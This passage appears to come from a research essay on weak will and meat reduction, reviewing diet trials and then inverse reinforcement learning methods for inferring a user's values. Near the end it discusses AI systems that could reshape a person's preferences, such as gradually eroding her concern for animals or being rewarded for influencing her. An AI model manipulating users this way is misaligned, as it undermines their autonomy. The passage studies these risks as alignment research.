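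After the class in the same experiment, 34% of students agreed to a more specific intention than the one in the British diaries. For at least the next month, they would eat no factory-farmed meat, or would eat it at most once a week if that proved too hard. Meat appeared in 32% of these students' larger purchases, compared with 47% for students who didn't agree. Those who bought meat may still have kept to their intention, because it allowed them meat once a week and students in the courses averaged less than one larger purchase a week on campus. We can't tell how many ate more meat than they intended without knowing what they ate elsewhere.

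### Why the professors and the students seem to differ

The studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. The ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely to have eaten mammal meat than the professors outside philosophy, while the Riverside students bought meat 7 to 9 percentage points less often after the class. The professors answered a question about a single meal, whereas the researchers had thousands of receipts from the students, so they could detect a difference that was too small to detect in the survey.

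The difference could also be real. Schwitzgebel suggests that people mostly eat as their peers do. An ethicist can change her opinion without changing what her colleagues order at lunch, whereas students who discuss meat for an hour may come to think that avoiding it is more normal than they had supposed. Ethicists may also have already made any changes to their diets when they were students. Ruth resembles the ethicists in both respects, because she has known the arguments for years and eats on Fridays with people who order burgers.

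According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first experiment that social influence had mattered most and rational argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger part. All the teaching assistants who led the 2017 discussions about meat were vegetarians, so their example could have changed what the students bought. In 2019 most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 28% to 23% among the meat-eaters' students and from 30% to 23% among the vegetarians' students. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require a vegetarian teacher, although classmates may still have influenced one another.

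The effect may not last. At Riverside it showed no sign of fading over several weeks. But the Occidental researchers followed purchases for a whole academic year, and by the end students were buying about as much meat as before the class. The students may have still believed what they had learned but stopped acting on it, or it may have come to matter less to them.

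## What happens when people are helped to keep the intention

Some of the students who bought less meat after an hour's discussion may have already wanted to cut down and needed only a reminder. Researchers can test this more directly by helping people who say they want to eat less meat. If their wish is real and their will is weak, help should change what they eat, especially among those with the strongest intentions. If the wish is idle, few people should want help, and it should make little difference.

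Neither prediction is fully reliable. Someone who knows no meatless recipes may eat more meat than she intends without being weak-willed, so if a cookbook helps her, that shows nothing about her will. Someone with no wish to cut down might still do it for a month to please a researcher who is paying her.

### Turning an intention into a plan

Loy, Wieber and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Sustainable Food Consumption*, tested a technique called mental contrasting with implementation intentions. If Ruth used it, she would write down:

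1. A goal, such as one vegetarian day a week.
2. The best result of reaching it, which she then imagines in detail.
3. The two main obstacles in her way, which she also imagines.
4. Two if-then plans for each obstacle, one for overcoming it and one for preventing it.

If one obstacle for Ruth is that her colleagues like burgers, her plans might be "If everyone else orders a burger, then I will order the chilli" and "If we are choosing a restaurant, then I will suggest the curry house." Psychologists think such plans help people notice the situation when it arises and act without deliberating. This fits Holton's advice that Ruth shouldn't reopen the question at the table. Her plans would also be close to resolutions, because she makes them with a particular obstacle in mind.

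The experiment involved 60 people at a German university, mostly students. They kept a meat diary for a week and rated how strongly they intended to cut down. Everyone then read about the reasons for eating less meat, and about half also did the planning exercise. The participants kept diaries again the following week and in the fifth week of the study, which 55 of them completed.

Among people who had made plans, those with stronger intentions cut down on meat more (r = .54 in the first week afterwards and .53 in week five). Among those who had only read the information, intentions were almost unrelated to how much people cut down (r = −.06 and .14). The planning exercise made no extra difference for people with weak intentions. This is roughly what we would expect if many of the intentions were sincere but people needed help to act on them.

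The groups were small, though. With 28 people in the information group, a correlation of −.06 is compatible with a true value from about −.4 to .3. The planners also ate more meat to begin with (109 grams a day against 87), so they had more to cut, and both groups ended up at about 60 grams. When Loy and colleagues compared smaller groups matched on how much meat they ate at the start, intentions still predicted the first week's reduction better among planners. But by week five, the difference between the groups could have been chance.

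The information group cut down by almost a third without making plans. Keeping a diary may have been enough, since some participants said they were surprised by how much meat they ate. A person who eats more meat than she realizes isn't weak-willed for that reason.

### Asking people to try

In *Effectiveness of an Online Programme to Tackle Individual's Meat Intake through SElf-regulation*, Frie, Stewart and colleagues (2022) recruited 151 British adults who ate meat at least five times a week and wanted to eat less. After everyone had recorded the meat they ate for a week, the researchers asked one group just to try to cut down. People in the other group set a goal and planned one action a day for four weeks, such as making a main meal vegetarian. Each morning they reported whether they had done it.

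In week five, the planners were eating 40 grams less meat a day than the others, after adjusting for what they ate at the start. By week nine, the difference was 12 grams, which could easily be chance. But both groups had cut down by much more than that. The planners had gone from 221 grams a day to 107, and the people who had only been asked to try had gone from 231 to 122.

People who said they wanted to eat less meat roughly halved their intake once somebody asked them to start, and those who got no further help cut back nearly as much in the end. Taken at face value, this fits poorly with both the idea that the wish is idle and the idea that the will is weak.

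However, the figures for the first week look too high. They average 226 grams a day, nearly three times the national average implied by the statistics Frie and colleagues cite, and 12 people reported eating more than 1.5 kilograms in a day. Some participants may have miscounted their servings at first, and all knew the researchers wanted them to cut down. The planners were also more likely to drop out before week five (12 of 79, compared with 4 of 72), and those who left may have been struggling most.

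When planners didn't carry out the day's action, one of the most common reasons they gave was other people, such as family and friends. The British meal diaries were consistent with this.

### Pledging to go without meat

*Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones* (Piazza, Gregson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed data from 325 meat eaters in the UK, Germany and Australia, most of them women. The researchers recruited them for a study of food habits, then randomly chose which sessions of participants to invite to pledge to go 28 days without meat. Pledgers agreed to "do their best", with no penalty for failing. Every day, people in both groups used their phones to report what they had eaten and upload a photo of their main meal, mainly to discourage misreporting.

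Pledgers ate less meat than non-pledgers in all three countries, but many pledgers still ate some. The paper's estimates imply that German pledgers ate meat about 78% less often than Germans who hadn't pledged. The difference was about 47% in Australia and about a quarter in the UK, where pledgers had started with the weakest intentions.

Pledgers who began with more motivation and confidence ate less meat over the month (r = −.59), even though nobody had asked them to make if-then plans. This correlation is with how much meat people ate, not how much they cut down, so it doesn't contradict the German planning experiment. People who already ate little meat were probably more confident that they could go without it.

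Piazza and colleagues also measured how conflicted people felt about meat, using statements such as "I feel bad about eating meat". If the pledge worked by helping people live up to their own standards, it should have helped conflicted people most. They did eat less meat, but the pledge didn't clearly reduce their consumption more than other people's, except when the researchers counted fish as meat. Some of the pledge's effect may therefore have come from people simply doing what they had told the researchers they would do.

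A month after the study ended, pledgers were eating about as much meat as before it began, although this comparison relies on what they ate on a single day.

In Marty, Biehlmann and colleagues' *The "Eat Less Meat" one-month challenge* (2025), all 366 participants were French students who had signed up to eat less meat. Each chose a target of eating meat six times a week, three times a week or not at all. The researchers then randomly assigned them to start in February or wait until June, so that the two groups would be equally willing to cut down.

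During February, the first group ate 67 grams less meat a day than before, and the waiting group ate 33 grams less. By May, the waiting group still hadn't started the challenge, but its reduction was 47 grams, close to the first group's 50.

Signing up may have been enough to make the waiting group act. But by May they were also reporting 18% fewer calories than in January, so they may have been eating less of everything, or growing tired of a questionnaire about 125 foods and drinks. The first group ended up with a weaker habit of eating meat than the waiting group, and animal welfare mattered slightly more to them when they chose food, but they did not eat less meat than the waiting group.

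Giving people food made the biggest lasting difference. In *Replacing meat with alternative plant-based products (RE-MAP)*, half of 115 volunteers who regularly ate meat received free meat substitutes for four weeks, along with recipes, information and success stories.

| Trial | Help | Extra reduction at first, grams a day | Extra reduction later, grams a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues | One planning exercise | 19 (could be chance) | 23 in week five |
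| Frie and colleagues | Four weeks of daily planning | 40 | 12 (could be chance) four weeks later |
| Marty and colleagues | A one-month challenge | 34 | 3 (could be chance) three months later |
| *RE-MAP* | Four weeks of free substitutes | 63 | 39 four weeks later |

The last row fits the idea that people want to eat less meat, other things being equal. If Ruth values the burger £3 more than the chilli, a free and tasty alternative could change her order without any improvement in her self-control. But the trial can't distinguish this explanation from weak self-control, because a freezer full of vegetarian sausages also helps someone who struggles to resist meat at the supermarket.

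### Veganuary and the taste for meat

Veganuary had over half a million official participants in 2021. According to its own survey, which Piazza and colleagues cite, 59% of those who pledged in 2020 said they had succeeded.

People who join such campaigns are unusual, however. In *A New Way of Eating*, Grassian (2019) spent a year following more than 1,500 participants in seven British campaigns, and 82% were already cutting down on meat or, in many of the vegan campaigns, vegetarian. A vegetarian who gives up cheese for a month counts as a success, but that is not evidence that meat eaters can keep to their plans. Meat reducers often succeeded in the short term but were unlikely to keep it up. Those who already avoided the most animal products were the most likely to meet their goals.

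*The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (Becker, Kozmér and colleagues, 2022) followed 40 people who still ate meat in December and planned to take part in Veganuary. Only 11 ate no meat in January. Of those who lapsed, 12 mentioned the people they lived with, and 11 mentioned things such as temptation, habit or a lack of perseverance.

None of the successful participants who gave psychological explanations for their success credited strong self-control. One said, "I did not think about what I was missing out on", a strategy similar to that of the children in Mischel's studies who covered their eyes.

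The participants also rated pictures of cooked meat before and after the month. Those who had cut down more tended to report a larger increase in disgust (the correlation between the change in meat eating and the change in disgust was −.44). Becker and colleagues think that eating less meat made the participants find it more disgusting. But the study had no comparison group, and somebody disgusted for another reason, such as watching an unpleasant video, would also have eaten less. A separate test of the participants' automatic associations showed no such pattern.

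Some vegetarians report both disgust at meat and cravings for it, so people who grow disgusted by meat may still want it. In the smartphone experiment, people who pledged to avoid meat craved it more than those who hadn't. The Veganuary participants had chosen to give up meat, which might explain why their feelings changed differently. A month without meat may therefore weaken some volunteers' taste for it, as the imaginary pill would.

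### People who stop being vegetarian

The *Study of Current and Former Vegetarians and Vegans* (Humane Research Council, 2014), a survey of 11,399 people in the United States, suggests that most people who give up meat go back to it. About 2% of adults were vegetarian or vegan, and about 10% used to be. From the exact figures, the Council, now called Faunalytics, calculated that 84% of people who adopt such a diet abandon it.

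The 84% isn't the chance that someone who is vegetarian today will lapse. The survey didn't follow anybody over time, the figure includes people who gave up after a few weeks, and some of the current vegetarians will presumably stop later. In the British studies that *Methods and participant characteristics in the Cancer Risk in Vegetarians Consortium* describes, generally more than about 70% of vegetarians were still in that group when researchers surveyed them again. Both figures can be right if many people try the diet briefly and those who continue past that point tend to stay with it.

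In a Chinese study in the same collection, 69% of the vegetarians later reported eating meat. Their incomes had risen in the meantime, and the researchers think many had avoided meat because they couldn't afford it, so eating it later didn't mean they had failed to keep an intention.

In the American survey, the main reasons for lapsing included dissatisfaction with the food (32%) and health (26%). Faunalytics' *How Many Former Vegetarians and Vegans Are There?* reports that 37% of former vegetarians and vegans were interested in resuming the diet. These people are the most likely to feel that they failed by their own standards, though interest in a diet is weaker than an intention to follow it. The other 63% may have changed their minds, or may have found the diet too hard and then stopped minding, like the version of Ruth who gives up after two years of trying.

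### How much the average trial achieves

*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined randomized trials of 112 ways of getting people to eat fewer animal products, with about 87,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, a unit based on how much consumption varies from person to person. Among the German students in the planning experiment, that would be about 3 grams of meat a day, much less than a bite of a burger. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced the estimate to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

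Most of the trials tried to persuade people to eat less meat, often with leaflets, articles or videos, and many participants had never said they wanted to cut down. Failing to persuade them isn't evidence about whether people who have already resolved to eat less meat could do so with help.

The main analysis also excludes the trials by Loy, Piazza, Frie and their colleagues, because their comparison groups received information about eating less meat and Green and colleagues required a comparison group that received no treatment. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that had narrowly missed their criteria, the average effect rose to 0.20. That could mean that the excluded methods work better, or that weaker studies overestimate effects. The especially large effects came from studies that were small or measured results immediately, which favors the second explanation.

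Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products*, questions the smaller figure. Jan praises the analysis for its open data but objects that it excludes small studies unnecessarily, handles missing data badly and involves too much guessing about effect sizes.

Although the effects generally fade, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante reported in a later paper on their class about meat and the climate that students ate less meat for three years. The effect may therefore have lasted longer than the first year's receipts suggested.

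### Deciding ahead and accepting a restriction

A sharper test would be to have meat reducers order Friday's dinner on Monday. If they usually give in to temptation at the table, they should order less meat in advance than they would there. If they want to eat less meat only when other things are equal, ordering early shouldn't matter much. None of the trials above compared orders placed days ahead with orders placed at the table, so the best evidence is indirect and comes from studies of snacks and groceries.

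Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose again when they brought the snacks the workers had picked a week earlier, and many more people took something unhealthy. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), the economists Sally Sadoff, Anya Samek and Charles Sprenger found that people in two grocery delivery programs also often changed their advance choices when the food arrived. People probably do something similar with meat. But a shopper who swaps apples for biscuits is choosing between her health and her pleasure, as Anna does, and concern for cows might affect that later choice more or less than concern for health does.

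The other clear test is whether people will restrict their own later choices. Meat eaters do accept mild restrictions. Only three people declined the pledge in the smartphone experiment when they first heard about it, but breaking it carried no penalty, and declining meant withdrawing from a study that paid about £30. The French students had freely signed up for their challenge, yet only 26% chose to eat no meat, and those students had been eating it fewer than four times a week. In the survey that Becker and colleagues used to find participants, only 60 of 1,125 people were meat eaters who planned a meat-free January. That is a much smaller share than the fifth of British meat eaters who intend to cut down within four weeks, but a month without meat is also much stricter than what most of them intend.

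None of these people paid for a restriction, and the researchers paid many of them to take part. But some people will risk money to make themselves buy healthier groceries. In *Healthier by Precommitment* (2014), Janet Schwartz and colleagues invited households that already got 25% off healthy food to put that discount at stake. They would lose it in any month when they failed to raise the share of healthy items in their shopping by five percentage points. The 36% of households that accepted raised the share by an average of 3.5 points, while those that declined showed no such increase. The households that accepted evidently meant it, since they had something to lose, but on average they fell short of their target.

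People who turn down such offers may still want to change. When Sadoff and colleagues offered grocery delivery customers the chance to make their advance choices binding, about half agreed, but those who agreed tended to be the ones who changed their choices less. The people who most needed the restriction may not have realized that they did. So if Ruth refuses on Monday to lock in Friday's chilli, she may care very little about cows, or she may be sure that this time she will order it anyway.

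## How an AI system could infer values from someone who breaks resolutions

If Ruth won't lock in Friday's chilli, an AI system that orders her dinners has to interpret her refusal, along with her messages about eating less meat and a year of restaurant receipts. Researchers have developed mathematical methods for inferring people's values from such records, and some allow for people who make plans and then abandon them.

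### Inferring values from choices

Most of these methods are forms of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn as much reward as possible, and a "reward function" specifies how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from an expert's demonstrations, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Engineers have used it to guide self-driving cars in places the cars have never been.

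If Ruth were the expert and ordering dinner were the skill, a system could proceed like this:

1. List the values Ruth might have, such as liking the burger more than the chilli or the reverse, and give each a starting probability.
2. Assume something about how a person with those values would choose.
3. Calculate how likely Ruth's actual orders would be for each set of values.
4. Raise the probability of the values that made her orders likely, and lower the rest.

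The system's conclusions depend heavily on how it assumes choices relate to values. A common assumption is that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(score), where the score measures how much the person values it. Between two dishes, the person chooses one they value slightly more slightly over half the time, and one they value much more nearly always. If Ruth orders 40 burgers and 10 chillis in a year, the system concludes that she values the burger more and treats the chillis as slips.

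Inferring values directly from choices assumes that people value what they choose. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) examines whether language models can learn a user's preferences and give advice that fits them. It uses the standard framework, in which choices reveal preferences.

Many mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. A system that assumes errors are random can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Someone who knows that people usually underestimate how long things take can tell that the student wanted to finish sooner.

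People's choices can also mislead when they are still learning. Ruth may order burgers only because she hasn't yet found a restaurant that makes a good chilli. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer preferences from somebody who gets better at choosing over time. They prove that some methods will work in some of these cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

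### A vegetarian cafe and two donut stores

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) changed the second step to allow for two kinds of systematic error, false beliefs and present bias. Their simulated people use hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything delayed by *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures how strongly they favor the present.

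The simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but the route passes a donut store, and she goes in. Her route makes little sense if she has consistent preferences and knows the area. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to an identical store nearer to where she started, and if she preferred the cafe, she would have kept walking.

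Alice's behavior makes sense if she is what Evans and colleagues call naive, meaning she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She correctly predicts what she will do later, so she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid the tempting store.

The model infers from Alice's walk that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have resisted the donuts.

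The most useful example for Ruth's case involves three lunches, in which the same person eats donuts twice and takes the long way round to the cafe once. A model that assumes consistency infers that she prefers donuts. It must treat the cafe lunch as chance, so it can't predict her later lunches with much confidence. A model that allows for present bias gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and a higher one if random slips are assumed to be rarer. The difference comes from the detour, a kind of commitment device that someone who preferred donuts would have no reason to use.

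Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the walks. One group of 120 people had already seen the walker go straight to the cafe on two other days. The explanations they rated highest were that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. Other people saw just one walk, and they favored false beliefs and ordinary preferences over present bias as explanations. An example of a false belief explanation is that Alice didn't know the nearer donut store was open.

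After seeing the three lunches, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the cafe. With a margin of error of 7 points, opinion could be evenly split, though 54% is more than we would expect if people had just counted lunches. The comparison also assumes that people are good judges of what others prefer. Observers tend to think that whatever behavior they approve of reflects a person's true self, so some of the 54% may just have thought that a vegetarian lunch was better than a donut. Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority for later work.

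### Two explanations of Ruth's burgers

We can apply the same method to Ruth. Suppose a burger is worth 10 to her while she eats it and −6 the next day, when she regrets it, while the chilli is worth 4 on both days. Ruth discounts hyperbolically, with *k* = 2, so she divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + 2*d*.

At the table, the burger scores 10 − 6/3 = 8 and the chilli scores 4 + 4/3 = 5.33. If she orders on Sunday for Friday, five days ahead, the burger scores 10/11 − 6/13 = 0.45 and the chilli scores 4/11 + 4/13 = 0.67.

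| | On the day | The day after | Score at the table | Score five days ahead | Total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 10 | −6 | 8 | 0.45 | 4 |
| Chilli | 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 8 |

A contented Ruth doesn't discount, and she values the burger at 8 and the chilli at 5.33. If choice probabilities are proportional to exp(score), she and the Ruth who discounts both order the burger at the table 93.5% of the time. The system couldn't tell them apart from these orders, however many it observed.

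One order placed on Sunday is much more informative. The present-biased Ruth would order the chilli 55.6% of the time and the contented Ruth 6.5% of the time, so that order favors present bias by about 8.6 to 1. If the system started with equal probabilities for the two explanations, it would now give present bias a probability of about 90%. An advance order for a burger would favor the contented Ruth, but only by about 2 to 1, because the present-biased Ruth also orders burgers on Sunday fairly often. Both dishes are so far in the future that their scores are small and close together, so random slips matter more.

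However, the 8.6 to 1 ratio depends on which alternative we compare with the present-biased Ruth. Suppose a third Ruth gets the same value from each meal but divides it by three for every day of delay. She is very impatient, but her preferences never reverse. At the table, she also scores the burger 8 and the chilli 5.33. On Sunday, those scores are only 0.033 and 0.022, so she still slightly prefers the burger but orders almost at random, choosing the chilli 49.7% of the time. One advance order for chilli therefore favors the present-biased Ruth over the impatient one by only 1.1 to 1. On average, it would take about 300 advance orders, or six years of weekly orders, to get evidence as strong as 8.6 to 1.

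Strack and Taubinsky (2026) are similarly cautious about people who change their advance orders, as many grocery delivery customers did. People can learn something between the two choices, so a change of order doesn't prove that their preferences are inconsistent. Under a common assumption about the shape of preferences, researchers can rule out consistency only if people always reverse their ranking of some pair of options, which rarely happens. But Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can detect inconsistency when preferences can be "priced out". For example, the system could find out what Ruth would pay on Sunday to have one dish instead of the other. The present-biased Ruth would pay a little for the chilli, and the impatient Ruth would pay a little for the burger.

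### Which score is her value?

Even if the system became certain that Ruth was present-biased, it would still have to decide what she values. Without discounting, the chilli scores 8 and the burger scores 4. By her scores at the table, the burger gets 8 and the chilli gets 5.33. Both sets of scores summarize the same explanation of her behavior and predict the same orders, so her orders could not show which set represents what she values.

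Evans and colleagues use the undiscounted values, and so assume that Saturday matters as much as Friday. This assumption is reasonable, but it is a normative judgment about how much Ruth's later experience ought to count, and it doesn't come from the data. Someone who thinks people value what they choose could accept every number in the table and still order the burger. The total also depends on how far into the future we count. If Ruth would be glad in five years that she hadn't missed those dinners, including that gladness could put the burger ahead again.

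The model also fits some reasons for eating less meat better than others. Anna's high cholesterol would harm her later, so it makes sense that she discounts it. Ruth is worried about cows, and the cow is already dead by Friday, so there is no later harm to it for her to discount. To fit her into the table, we had to replace her concern for the cow with her own bad feeling on Saturday, which means the model treats what Sen calls commitment as sympathy.

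Anna's preference on Sunday for the chilli is not a second-order desire either, because it only ranks two dinners in advance. She could rank them the same way and be delighted with her appetite for meat. Beth's detour comes closer, because it shows that she expects a desire to move her and acts to prevent this. But she might avoid the donut store just to get the lunch she wants, as she would avoid a busy road, without caring which desire she acts on. The model would need to include rankings of rankings, as Jeffrey's did, to represent a second-order desire.

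### What behavior can't settle

So far we have assumed that the system knows how Ruth discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that even this knowledge isn't enough to determine her values.

They begin with someone who divides by 1 + *d* and is thinking of joining a gym. Membership costs 1 now, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. But once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate describe three ways she could handle this:

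- A resolute person joins and exercises, because she sticks to the preferences she started with.
- A naive person joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't join.

Skalse and Abate then suppose that an observer knows which of these people she is, how she discounts, and how likely she is to take each action in every situation. They prove that, for nearly any set of situations, different sets of values would produce exactly the same behavior but make different choices best once the bias is removed. This applies to every method of inference, however much data it has.

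Ruth's dinners show how this can happen. Suppose she discounts as before, but the burger is worth 8 on the day, the chilli is worth 5.33, and neither affects her afterwards. Her scores at the table are still 8 and 5.33, so she orders the same meals. But without discounting, the burger now scores higher, 8 to 5.33, whereas before the chilli did, 8 to 4. Advance orders would distinguish these two cases. But if meals can also affect her two days later, other sets of values will match all her orders, both at the table and five days ahead. In this example, the values needed to reverse the conclusion are implausibly large, so a system with sensible starting assumptions might still get the right answer.

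Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know what Ruth's biases are either. They split her into a reward function, which contains what she values, and a "planner", which turns her values into behavior and contains all her biases. Any values at all are compatible with what she does, if we are free to choose the planner. At the extremes, all of these accounts fit her orders perfectly:

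- Ruth values ordering exactly what she orders, and she never makes a mistake.
- Ruth values nothing, and her orders have nothing to do with values.
- Ruth wants to avoid exactly what she orders, and she always makes the worst possible choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. By this measure, all three accounts are about as simple as any account can be. A sensible account is longer because it also has to describe Ruth's actual biases. Choosing the simplest account that fits therefore favors the last two, absurd as they are, along with the first, which is an extreme version of the view that people value what they choose.

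Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions", which can't be inferred from behavior. Some assumptions can still be better than others, and the two point out that people judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree. A designer could assume, for instance, that what Ruth says when she is calm and well fed is some evidence of what she values. But the designer would be choosing to trust Ruth's reflection, because her receipts don't show whether it deserves trust.

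### Thoughtful and impulsive selves

Some researchers make this choice openly by treating the user as two selves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl because the guest likes chips, or move it because the guest wants help to stop eating them. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be a safer choice.

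In one model of online platforms, a user's impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, a thoughtful "system 2" decides whether to stay. Suppose Ruth watches recipe videos. While she is interested, each video is worth 1.5 to her system 2, and the time she spends on it is worth 1. She stays interested for five videos on average, so her average net benefit is 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5.

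Suppose the platform makes the videos more "moreish", so that each has a 50% chance of leading her straight into the next. On average, she watches one more video after she has lost interest, which leaves her worse off by 1. The platform could instead find better videos that keep her interested for six videos.

| Change to the videos | Average number watched | Net benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 |
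| More moreish | 6 | 1.5 |
| More interesting | 6 | 3 |

Counting videos doesn't distinguish the last two cases. If the platform keeps making the videos more moreish, Ruth will watch more of them, up to an average of 7.5 per session. Beyond that, opening the app would leave her worse off on balance, and her thoughtful side will give it up altogether. In the model, this happens even though the platform's goal is to make her happy. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) likewise shows that treating a two-system person as a rational actor can lead to advice that makes her worse off.

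Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. That seems right for the chips but not for Leah, because her eating disorder controls her deliberate thinking and she finally ate on impulse.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what such a user would have to do to make the platform serve her. In its model, her thoughtful side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long to stay. Suppose burger videos hold Ruth for ten minutes on average and chilli recipes for four, but the recipes do her more good. A platform that maximizes her viewing time will keep showing burgers unless she opens fewer than 40% of them. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later.

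Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and calls the necessary foresight the burden of alignment. If Ruth is less farsighted, the platform shapes her behavior to its own ends. But she needs considerably less foresight if she can send even a signal that takes a little effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else for her. This partly answers the complaint that stating a wish takes no effort, since she would have no reason to make the effort of clicking if she were happy with the burgers.

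### Formal versions of endorsement

None of these models represents a desire about a desire. After his work with Mindermann, Armstrong sketched a system that would. It would ask Ruth short hypothetical questions, because a long conversation might create new preferences. It would weight each preference by how strongly she held it. Her preferences about her own preferences would then raise or lower those weights before the system added everything up.

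Suppose Ruth's enjoyment of the burger has a weight of 5 and her concern for the cow has a weight of 2. If she mildly wishes she craved burgers less, the system might cut the 5 to 4, and she would still get the burger. If she wishes it fervently, the system might cut the 5 to 1, and she would get the chilli. (These amounts are only for illustration, since the proposal leaves a lot of freedom about how to combine preferences.)

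This is more moderate than saying that people value what they endorse, because a strong desire can still count despite a weak wish to be rid of it. It also stops the regress Watson described by letting each preference adjust only those at lower levels. But this rule is a stipulation, so it doesn't answer Watson's question about the authority of higher desires.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, formalize endorsement differently, for AI systems that interact with someone for long enough to change what she wants. They define "reflective endorsement" by looking back from the end of a period. Let τ be everything that happened, including how the person's preferences changed, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. A system's conduct is acceptable only if

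D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate.

If this were the only condition, a system could meet it by changing the person. Imagine two systems that order Ruth's dinners for a year. One finds her better and better chillis until she looks forward to them. The other keeps suggesting dinners with people who joke about vegetarians until she no longer cares about cows. At the end of the year Ruth has no regrets in either case, so both systems pass. A system that did nothing while she got tired of failing and stopped minding would pass too. Another of Kanwal and Tran's conditions limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments, but Ruth would also have less conflict if she had fewer commitments.

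Kanwal and Tran add a separate condition to prevent this, called bounded influence. It limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They also require that a system not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, so it couldn't tell Ruth that cows feel nothing.

These conditions would rule out the crudest manipulation. But if the limits were loose enough, a system could still slowly wear down Ruth's concern for cows using only true statements. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for others to set. The formula also counts every change equally, so if Ruth asked for help in losing her taste for meat, giving it would count against the same limits as eroding her concern for cows. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is a poor baseline in cases such as addiction, where a person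 may need to change.

A stricter rule would require Ruth's approval both before and after her preferences changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that existing training methods may reward systems for influencing people in questionable ways. It also considers allowing only conduct that is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes this test, and often little else will. If doing nothing means letting Ruth order for herself, the system would have to do that, because Friday's Ruth would veto the chilli.

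### Asking compared with inferring

A system that only watches Ruth is also ignoring an obvious source of information. It could ask her.

An AI system could ask someone why she wants to eat less meat. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that the usual models discard this information, because they record how much a person values each outcome but not that she values one for the sake of another. For example, someone who gets a flu jab probably does it to avoid the flu, and anyone who knows that can predict how she will feel about many other things. Similarly, Ruth and Anna could have identical scores for burgers and chilli, but if the restaurant introduced beef grown from cells, Ruth would probably be delighted and Anna would still be worried about her cholesterol. Asking them why they want to eat less meat might reveal this difference,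 which a year of receipts wouldn't show.

People's answers can be informative even about things that recommender systems are designed to predict. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from the film website MovieLens, which had asked members to predict their ratings of films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later.

| Who made the prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of films put in the right order |
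|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders that the researchers trained | 0.54–0.59 | 64–67% |

Adding a member's guess to all the information the recommenders used cut their squared error by 26%. This doesn't seem to be because the guesses influenced the later ratings. Some members had rated a film years earlier and then reported that they hadn't seen it, and their guesses correlated almost as well with those old ratings (0.67). The members had less of an advantage at ranking films, and the difference between them and the trained recommenders there could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

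The main drawback of asking was that people rarely answered. Members ignored 98.8% of about three million prompts, and the 551 cases come from only 277 people, who had chosen to watch the films and then to rate them. A system also couldn't ask once and reuse the answer, because members' earlier guesses about other films didn't replace a guess about the film in question. For Ruth, this suggests asking about the dishes on Friday's menu, not just about meat in general.

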